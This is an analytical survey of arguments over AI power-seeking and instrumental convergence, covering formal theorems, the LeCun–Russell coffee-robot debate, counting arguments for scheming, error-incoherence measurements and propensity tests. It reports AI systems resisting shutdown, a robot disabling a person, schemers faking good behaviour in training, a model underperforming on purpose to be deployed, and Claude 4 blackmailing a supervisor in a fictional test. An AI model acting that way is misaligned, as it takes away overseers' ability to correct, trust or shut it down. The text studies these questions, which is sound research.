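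Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the theorems to training in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They asked which goals would fit the rewards an agent had received in training, and what those goals would imply in a new situation where it could avoid shutdown. If neither shutdown nor some other state, such as sitting in a garden, came up in training, swapping the rewards of those two states would not change any reward the agent received. A goal that favours shutdown therefore fits the training as well as a goal that favours the garden. Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard about smiley faces had the same structure, since two different rules fitted all fifteen of the AI's examples.

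The agent in their argument can collect the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the garden's reward repeatedly. If shutdown is worth 5 and the garden 1, and γ is 0.9, the garden's total worth is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent avoids shutdown even though its single reward is larger. If γ is 0.5, the garden is worth only 2 and the agent accepts shutdown. The argument therefore needs a high γ. In the 2019 model, a machine that is off keeps collecting the reward for being off. The mathematics doesn't determine which model better describes a real shutdown, and a modeller who lets the agent collect the shutdown reward only once has already made shutdown less attractive.

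*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* is a better guide to real machines than the earlier theorems because it considers only goals that training leaves open. It also suggests a partial remedy, which is to include shutdown in training and reward the agent for accepting it. Swapping the two rewards would then change the training rewards. The agent could still treat a new kind of shutdown differently from those it met in training.

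### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study the same question and reached a more modest conclusion. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, and asked which choices she would be more likely than not to make. He found that Sia would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve her desires, and choices that give her more choices later.

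A numerical example shows the first bias. Suppose Sia can choose outcome A for certain, outcome B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D. How much she values each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle, so it is less likely than A or B to be the best option. Its probability of being best is 7/24, or about 0.29, compared with about 0.35 each for A and B.

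That is a real bias but a small one, and the biases can conflict. Discussing a draft online, Gallow considered an action that gives Sia more choices later. She is somewhat biased towards it because more of her possible plans begin with it, and somewhat biased against it because those plans are less predictable. He had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a particular case. He also said that critics who disliked his results should object to how he had spread probability over Sia's desires, and asked them which distribution they would use instead. Appealing to ignorance doesn't settle that question, because the four-endings example gives 3/4 under one way of drawing the rewards and 1/2 under another.

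The second bias supports Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require them to. Its reason is that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. That is true once the agent has given up the goal, but it makes the decision while it still has the goal, as Bostrom's physics machine does. The paper's argument allows for a rational agent that doesn't plan this way, and a theorem about agents that do can't rule one out.

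Sharadin objected in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's thesis depends on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, the account has to specify what the comparison is with. A pay rise makes someone more likely to buy a house than no rise would, but perhaps not more likely than a better job would. The formal models at least avoid this difficulty, because they compare each option with the agent's other options.

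### What Thorstad thinks is missing

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often confuse: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to such a degree that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the third claim, which Thorstad argues the theorems don't establish.

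He raises three objections to the work of Turner and colleagues. The first is that their theorem concerns agents that avoid shutdown, and gives no reason to think such agents would try to disempower people. Avoiding shutdown would matter if a machine were already trying to do that, since people couldn't then stop it by switching it off. An agent with more POWER is in a better position to get what it wants, but what it wants might be to help people, save the whales or drink green tea. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about how far an agent would go to get power. A state can want power without wiping out all its competitors, perhaps because it puts at least some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

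This objection works against anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of catastrophe. It is weaker against someone who combines the theorem with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem, which does concern taking things from others. But that third theorem assumes that the agent cares little about people compared with what it stands to gain, so the combined argument depends on a claim about the agent's goal that neither theorem proves.

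In his second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with an invented place called Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can move between freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the machine could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would mean that people could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland.

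That sounds absurd, but objecting that no sophisticated machine would care which sheep it was counting means giving up the method of counting states. Anyone who treats a thousand ways of counting sheep as one state has to explain why a thousand ways of staying switched on are not also one state. A defender of the theorem could say that the world outside Dreamland varies in ways that matter for many goals, such as how many paperclips it contains or how many people are well. I think most people would find that plausible for the goals engineers have in mind. But it is still an assumption about which goals machines will have, and counting rearrangements was supposed to make such an assumption unnecessary.

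The third objection is that counting rearrangements of a machine's values matters only if the machine could easily have had different values. A machine that values shutdown at 9 and everything else at 3 or less will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it do something else. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't mere luck that he values helping more. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements in which he would commit a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

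The comparison works because his upbringing and nature explain his values. A machine's training would have to explain its values in the same way. Thorstad expects a superintelligence to need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. But a machine could reach that conclusion and still not act on it, as Bostrom pointed out to Yudkowsky in 1998. Thorstad also reports asking GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused and gave moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the objection, but much weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do when it was able to act.

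### Tarsney's partial defence

Thorstad had made much of this case in an earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. The philosopher Christian Tarsney answered him and Gallow in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and tried to save what was right in the original idea. He dropped the rewards at every step and considered an agent that cares only about final outcomes, whose probabilities depend on its choices. He assumed that its goal is chosen at random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no goal ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

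On his account, an agent gains power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. If one position offers everything that a second offers and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that survives can do other things besides nothing, and doing nothing has roughly the same result as being destroyed. Free information fits too, by a theorem of I. J. Good's, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

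Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent that prefers the more powerful position may accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it. If that position widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent will accept any sufficiently small risk.

Real choices seldom take this form, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes can have one of two devices. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

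| Agent | Value of first device | Value of second device |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent takes the first device because it wants to prevent the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent takes the second because it wants to make the one good outcome more likely. Nobody can say which device gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

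The problem largely disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that would help with nearly every goal. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most of these agents unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. In a world of many powerful agents, where none can hope for near-absolute power, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what they will do.

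One agent's power also needn't come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept anyone's suggestion, so each person has absolute power over the toppings. Once agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power limits another's, but he left it to others to work out when seeking power means taking it from people. He was also unsure how much weight to give the argument for catastrophe, partly because giving machines the right goals might not be hard.

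### From "most reward functions" to the system someone builds

The critics dispute the inference from what is true of most possible goals to what is true of an actual machine's goal, but none of them found a mistake in the proofs. Turner and colleagues had seen this difficulty themselves, noting that some rearrangements of a reward function may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

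The four-endings example shows how large the step is. Suppose engineers try to build a machine that accepts shutdown and succeed with probability q. If they fail, the machine gets a goal at random, and there are n alternatives to shutdown. The chance that the machine has a goal that favours avoiding shutdown is

(1 − q) × n/(n + 1)

If q is 0.95, the chance is about 0.05 whether there are 99 alternatives or a million, because n/(n + 1) is close to 1 in both cases. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on q, while the theorems concern n/(n + 1).

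The formula is also unfair to both sides, because engineers who fail usually get a goal close to the one they wanted, not a random one. That helps the critics if the goal still includes most of the concern for people that the engineers intended, but it helps the other side if the engineers wanted a machine that finishes difficult tasks and left out shutdown, as the makers of Omohundro's chess robot did.

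The value of q depends on how a particular training method turns examples and rewards into whatever the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything, so counting reward functions can't determine q.

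## 2019 to 2026: whether a trained machine would have goals at all

Some psychologists and machine-learning researchers doubt that a trained machine would pursue anything its makers hadn't told it to pursue. They think people expect a clever machine to want power because the cleverest creatures they know are other people, who often want it. The best-known version of this argument is *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015). Pinker considered whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its own safeguards, and asked, "Why would it want to?" Intelligence, he wrote, is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. He thought that people who expect robots to depose their masters were projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that tyrants exist because natural selection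 shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. Pinker also found it telling that few people who predict disaster imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from a 2018 book, Pinker compared the fear of robots to a worry that jets will one day swoop down and carry off cattle because they already fly better than eagles. He thought a designed machine could just as easily resemble the shmoos in Al Capp's comic strip, which cheerfully barbecue themselves for people to eat.

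Pinker's opponents accept his premise that intelligence doesn't supply goals, which is also part of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker's argument removes one possible source of a wish to dominate, evolutionary inheritance, but it doesn't affect Omohundro's argument. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because it couldn't play chess while unplugged, which requires no evolved drive to dominate.

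Pinker discussed machines that do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, such as one that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. He called such stories self-refuting because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. He wrote that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence itself. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. A machine could understand that the engineers want the town kept dry and still have the water level as its only goal. His point about testing is better, but it holds only if progress is slow enough for tests to keep up and machines behave the same way after testing as they did during it.

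Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that organisms have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, and that AI systems never went through natural selection. They also discussed dominance in animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. In both species males sometimes fight over females, so LeCun and Zador suspected that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

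The animals show that a clever creature needn't seek dominance. But the male elephants fight because only the strongest get to mate, so they are competing for something they want. A machine could also have a reason to compete, for electricity for example, even without hormones.

### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and other researchers argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan then includes pressing the button because, as Russell had told *Vanity Fair*, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Russell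 stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct to do this.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the person has a 1 per cent chance of switching it off. The robot's expected payoff is 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses the button.

LeCun gave five answers:

1. The robot's wish to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
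2. Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards in it.
3. Competent designers would include a way of adding new terms to the objective when they noticed bad behaviour, as education and laws do for people.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a human and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

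LeCun's answers about physical attack and guardian machines concern obstacles to the robot, not its motive. In his answer about delivered coffee, he conceded that the robot would have the motive until it delivered the coffee. His case about motive therefore depends on the safeguards. He compared Russell's worry to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, which is true but no reason to expect anyone to leave out the brakes.

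In the example, a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button reduces the yield from pressing it to 0.95, which is enough to make the robot leave the person alone. But if the person becomes 20 per cent likely to switch the robot off, ignoring the button yields only 0.80, so the robot presses it. A penalty greater than 1 would work however likely the person was to intervene, but it would cover only the button, and the robot might lock the kitchen door instead. Richard Mallah made this objection in the thread, saying that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective. He added that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.

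Zador asked who said that killing people was the best plan. He argued that a robot that wasn't omnipotent would risk retaliation, and that an omnipotent one could put a force field round its off switch. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the model as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things people are trying to avoid. Russell had shown that a motive for violence can arise without violent emotions. Zador wanted to know how often real situations resemble the model, which the model doesn't measure. Alexander Turner, posting as turntrout, later complained in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that both sides had missed this. He thought they should have debated how likely it is, given what people believe about a machine's objective, that seeking power is its best policy or that it learns to seek power.

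The best evidence in the thread came from LeCun's employer, Facebook, which he said had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell said this proved his point, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it proved his own, because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective. Both readings are fair, but Facebook could make the change because its ranking software did nothing to prevent it. A machine that planned ahead to protect its goal might have tried to stop the change. LeCun expected machines to be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify them directly, but this assumes that the machine doesn't interfere.

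Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine-learning researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objective right, while Russell wouldn't accept even a 0.1 per cent risk to humanity's existence. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person could release a dangerous machine even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones.

LeCun thought the argument premature. Until someone had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, they were "arguing about the sex of angels", a remark that headed The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019). Another of his points, which matters more now than it did then, was that engineers train AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and the finished systems then carry out their tasks without reference to it. Russell's robot wants coffee because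 he stipulated that it does, but a trained network comes with no such stipulation.

### What training selects for

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), Eric Drexler, whose plan for confining superhuman machines Vinge had criticised in 1993, argued from the difference between evolution and the way people make such networks. Every living thing descends from ancestors that all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies the rest of its abilities. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make it better at tasks such as predicting text and following instructions. Researchers then keep the designs and training methods that work well, and neither step scores the system on its own survival.

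Drexler expected this process to yield "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Many products also consist of dozens of models that each start up briefly, do one job and stop, so it isn't clear which "self" would want to go on existing. He pointed out that Bostrom's argument about instrumental goals applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to those that only reason about them. He is right, and writers who apply the argument to any sufficiently intelligent system leave out this condition.

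He compared AI systems to domestic animals, which breeders select for being useful and pleasant. He worried that systems selected to please might damage people's judgement and their control over their own lives, as social media feeds that maximise attention have already done.

Drexler allowed that systems could acquire goals in other ways. Language models learn from huge amounts of text by and about people who want to live and to have power, and can reproduce that behaviour when something in the context prompts it. Reinforcement learning, some architectures and the pursuit of profit could also produce goal-directed systems. He called these risks contingent because they depend on choices that developers could make differently. The distinction helps someone who wants to fix the problem, but such a system could still harm people in the meantime, because a program that imitates a person fighting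 for survival may do much the same things as one that has a survival drive.

Keith Henson forwarded Drexler's essay to a present-day list of extropians, and John Clark answered the next day. Clark, who had told the old list in 1998 that hardwired restraints were hopeless, was surprised that Drexler still held this view when AIs had already resorted to blackmail to avoid being turned off. Researchers had seen this behaviour in tests. Clark argued that once a neural network is complicated enough, whether it is a brain or a program, it is reasonable to say that it did something because it wanted to. But Drexler's account already allows for blackmail, as imitation of people in stories and news reports, so the behaviour alone doesn't show which of them is right.

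Clark also claimed that no mind can have a permanent top goal, because Turing had proved that such a mind would get stuck in an infinite loop. Turing actually proved that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. A machine with a fixed goal can still set a time limit on one approach and try another when the time runs out.

In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. The new version states that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct if their conditions hold. It also claims that the pessimist has the heavier burden of proof, because the pessimist has to show that *every* sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while Drexler has to show only that some designs stay under control.

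That is true if the pessimist says that disaster is inevitable whatever people build. But a forecast of disaster requires only one sufficiently powerful system of the wrong kind. Clemmensen had argued in 1998 that a single self-extending AI would be enough. Drexler's safe designs are useful to engineers, but they don't guarantee that every engineer will use them, and a customer who wants a job done without supervision has a reason to buy an autonomous agent.

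In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry goes further than Drexler and argues that "goal" means two different things. An animal's goals are drives that it carries into every situation, tied to a sense of self, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. He applies this distinction to deception. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no idea what it is doing, but its genes benefit because they spread if the trick works. A language model does not benefit in this way from fooling anybody, so Boudry says that it only appears to deceive.

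Whether the model has a stake in deceiving people matters little to someone deciding whether to trust its answer. Good's homing missile has no stake in hitting the aircraft, but it can still hit it. Boudry admits that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough. His argument works better against the further inference that a model that deceived someone must have selfish aims of its own.

*The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper by Boudry and Simon Friederich, responds to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that AI systems would undergo natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation and dominance. It replies that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. Boudry thinks that replicating programs could acquire real drives in the wild after millions of rounds of selection, and he supports a ban on releasing them. Some of his readers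 thought he had focused on the wrong source of goals. One pointed out that AI had recently been just a chatbot, that agents now pursued goals for about an hour at a time, and that this time was growing quickly. Such agents got their goals from developers and customers, without any evolution in the wild.

### Training for success

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, accepts that nobody has to program wants into a machine. It argues that training will produce something that works like wanting anyway, roughly as follows:

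1. Developers train AI to succeed at difficult tasks, by strengthening whatever went on inside the system when it succeeded.
2. Difficult tasks contain obstacles. A system that keeps trying and looks for ways round them succeeds more often than one that gives up.
3. Training therefore strengthens these habits, and they are useful for many tasks besides the ones in training.
4. A system with such habits steers towards results, much as a chess program steers towards winning, whether or not it feels anything.
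5. The results it steers towards may only be things that went along with success in training.

For the last step, Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to pass on their genes, partly by giving them a taste for sugar, which was a good guide to energy when food was scarce. Once people became clever enough, they invented contraceptives, and sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that an AI which mostly does what people want during training may not do so at all if it becomes more capable.

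The blog post *Computers Don't Want* (2025) fully accepts the book's claim about capability. It expresses no doubt that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but it questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all. For a forecast, though, treating an AI as though it had preferences is enough if doing so predicts what the AI does. Someone who plays against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to win. Experiments are needed to find out whether this works for a language model, which may seem to want different things on different days.

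*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for offering an extended metaphor instead of clear premises or a theory that data could refute. That criticism is fair when applied to the evolutionary analogy, which is a single case that differs from training in many ways. Developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect a system halfway through training, change its data and start again. The claim about persistence is easier to test. If it is right, systems trained on longer and harder tasks should be harder to deter.

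Drexler and the book disagree less about training than about what follows from it. Drexler says that a system trained to win a game isn't trained to want to play, which is true of a game that lasts an hour and then ends. Suppose instead that developers train a system on month-long projects, and that a fifth of the training runs end early because someone switches the system off. If those runs count as failures and the system can act to prevent them, training will strengthen whatever prevents them, even though survival isn't part of the score. Training won't have this effect if the developers count an interrupted run as neutral or reward the system for stopping when asked. So someone has to think of LeCun's safeguards in time to build them into the training itself.

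### Counting the schemers

Even if training produces goals, they might be the intended ones. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined a reason to doubt this in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He defines a schemer as a model that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. The "strict" counting argument is that a model needs fairly specific goals to get high reward without scheming, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training will serve nearly all of them. On this argument, "more" schemers than non-schemers get high reward, so other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

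Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version of the counting argument. He reasoned that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves significant weight unless someone can explain why training won't select one. He put the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent, assuming standard training methods and models that are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

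Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. Fitting the training examples does not determine what a network does on new ones, and far more of the possible networks that fit them get new examples wrong than right. By the same reasoning, training should nearly always produce networks that only memorise their examples. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained networks to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The networks learned to add, even though almost every function that fits those 992 answers gives wrong answers elsewhere.

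Some networks get their training examples right but new ones wrong, and they can be close to networks that get both right. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail in this way. These scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training passed among many such networks and arrived at one that scored 98.5 per cent.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should treat all outcomes as equally likely. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event would have a 50 per cent chance.

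The objection is sound against arguments that only count goals. As with the theorems about power, the number of bad goals doesn't determine how likely training is to produce one. If 99 bad goals and one good goal fit the training equally well, but training is a thousand times as likely to produce the good goal as any particular bad one, the good goal has about a 91 per cent chance. Turner, whose own theorems had counted reward functions, came to a similar view. In a memo on his site, turntrout, he criticises the prominent counting arguments and describes the alignment field as partly founded on confused ideas.

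In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defenders of the counting argument proposed counting a network's parameter settings instead of its behaviours. Many different settings can produce the same behaviour, and simpler behaviours generally have more settings that produce them. This method correctly predicts that networks learn to add. Steven Byrnes argued that it also still predicts bad goals, because human helpfulness is complicated to specify and the simplest possible goal would almost certainly be terrible. A critic asked what the counting contributed if the conclusion depended on how much weight each behaviour received. That objection seems right to me, and it means both sides need to know those weights.

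Byrnes had a better reply to the parody. A network that has only memorised old addition problems fails on new ones, but a schemer would answer those correctly too, since it gives good answers as long as it thinks they help it. Success on held-out examples can therefore rule out memorising but not scheming. This reply only works for a system that can already plan far ahead and knows when it is in training. Byrnes said he would agree that counting arguments were negligible evidence if neither ability was expected.

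In a simpler system, a small change to the training examples corrected a wrong goal. Researchers trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right instead of going for the coin, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the program learned to go for the coin. They could make that change because they knew which two goals the original games had failed to separate.

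Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains a goal in the sense that the counting argument requires. They thought it would be wasteful for a network to be a general planning engine that accepts any goal, as some discussions picture it, because a network does better by specialising in the tasks it gets. In their view, a network learns many habits that different contexts trigger, and people describe the pattern as a goal. They added that even a system with an internal objective might not pursue it inventively. In their example, a hospital program generates operation plans and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one that has staff keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It wouldn't blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery, because the second program only learned to recognise features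 of past plans.

The hospital program shows why we shouldn't assume that every internal score is a plan for the world. But it would still leave the patients untreated, and a system that ran the hospital for years and learned from the results might find cleverer ways to improve its rating. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their case against counting arguments doesn't support a number that low, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without giving a reason to rule it out. They also argued briefly that networks favour functions whose output doesn't change sharply in response to subtle cues, whereas a schemer's output must. That is evidence against scheming, but far too little to justify odds of a thousand to one.

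### Knowing what people value

Pinker had said that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what people meant. By 2023 language models could answer ordinary moral questions about as sensibly as most people, and Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued that this should change the debate. Earlier writers on AI risk had thought it very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. Developers could now describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask whether it was good, and the answer would usually match human judgement.

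Yudkowsky and others answered that they had doubted whether anyone could make a superintelligence care about human values, not whether it would understand them. The record supports this at least from 2006, when Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person. But Barnett had anticipated this answer. He claimed that developers had gained a usable description of what people value, and that this was progress on a problem the same writers had called hard.

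Barnett is right about the progress, since a designer can now use a language model's judgements of outcomes to train another system. But the system in training may learn to satisfy the judge without learning to value the outcomes the judge approves of, as a pupil may learn to please one examiner. A judge that does well on ordinary cases may also do badly on the strange ones a powerful optimiser would find, as the hospital program did when it preferred endless cleaning.

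### Consistent errors and inconsistent ones

A system that pursues a wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again, while one with no stable goal should fail in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of language models' error is of each kind. They split it with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its squared error is 16. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16, so its average squared error is also 16. Hägele and colleagues called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and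 1 for the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the models made more incoherent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained this, so they also split the attempts at each question at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although nearly as accurate. On an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

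Larger models weren't always more coherent. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, errors became less consistent with size or stayed about the same, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

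Averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers, so ten answers leave a tenth of it. But an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues concluded that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

These results count against the assumption that a more capable model must act more like Omohundro's chess robot. They don't show that larger models are more erratic overall, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. If bias² falls from 30 to 5 while variance falls from 10 to 5, incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, even though variance has halved. The measure can also miss a hidden aim. A burglar who tries a different window every night has the same aim each time, but looks inconsistent to someone who records only the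 windows. The models date from 2025, and most of the tasks had a known right answer, so the models had little reason to pursue any other goal.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledged a related limit. A model's bias can come from failing to learn what its training rewarded or from developers having rewarded the wrong thing, and they thought their tasks involved little of the second kind. They worried that greater capability could remove every error except that kind. Suppose a weak model has a bias of 3 from failing to learn its objective, a bias of 2 from a mistake in the objective, and a variance of 25. Its error is 5² + 25 = 50, half of it incoherent. A stronger model learns the objective perfectly and cuts its variance to 1, but keeps the bias of 2 from the developers' mistake. Its error is 2² + 1 = 5, of which 80 per cent is systematic.

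## 2023 to 2026: testing what models do when they are able to do harm

Hägele and colleagues measured how consistently models fail at ordinary tasks. Researchers now also directly test what models do when a harmful option is open to them, which forecasts of harm depend on too. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) divides this testing into two kinds. Capability evaluations measure whether a model could cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths. Alignment evaluations, which others call propensity evaluations, measure whether it tends to use its abilities to cause such harm.

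The Extropians had argued over ability and motive separately in 1996, and Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate tests for each. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including hacking, deceiving people, carrying out long plans, and telling a test apart from real use. For alignment, they wanted developers to check whether a model pursues goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown, or colludes with other AI systems against people.

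They also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims are bad. In effect the rule treats a harmful motive as certain until there is good evidence that it is less likely. This is sensible partly because the answer to "Why should it?" may be that a user, such as a terrorist, asked it to.

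### Why "it couldn't" stops working

Company safety frameworks have relied heavily on capability results. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since rewritten, defined a catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses that definition in a test of whether AI agents will help malicious users, for example by working on a biological weapon. The test measures propensity, although the user supplies the harmful aim. The paper also cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 11 of 32 AI systems could copy themselves. That is a capability result, and it doesn't show how often any of the 11 would copy itself in ordinary use.

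As long as a model is too weak to do serious harm, its developer can ignore its motives. If the chance that it is able to seize control of a country is 0.01, the chance that it does so can't be higher than 0.01, whatever its motives. If the chance that it is able rises to 0.9, this limit provides almost no reassurance, and the developer needs evidence about the model's motives or about obstacles to its seizing control.

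Testers can prove that a model is able to do something by getting it to succeed once. Evidence about motives is harder to get, because no number of harmless runs proves that a model will never do harm. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 10,000, a test of 100 runs will miss it 99 per cent of the time, but a million runs in ordinary use will produce about 100 cases.

The two kinds of test also depend on each other. If a model doesn't try, a capability test won't measure what it can do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and let it learn that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that information. Propensity results are harder to trust when a model can recognise a test, because it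 might behave well only during tests.

### Blackmail at an invented company

The best-known propensity test concerns blackmail. As Thorstad (2026) recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model.

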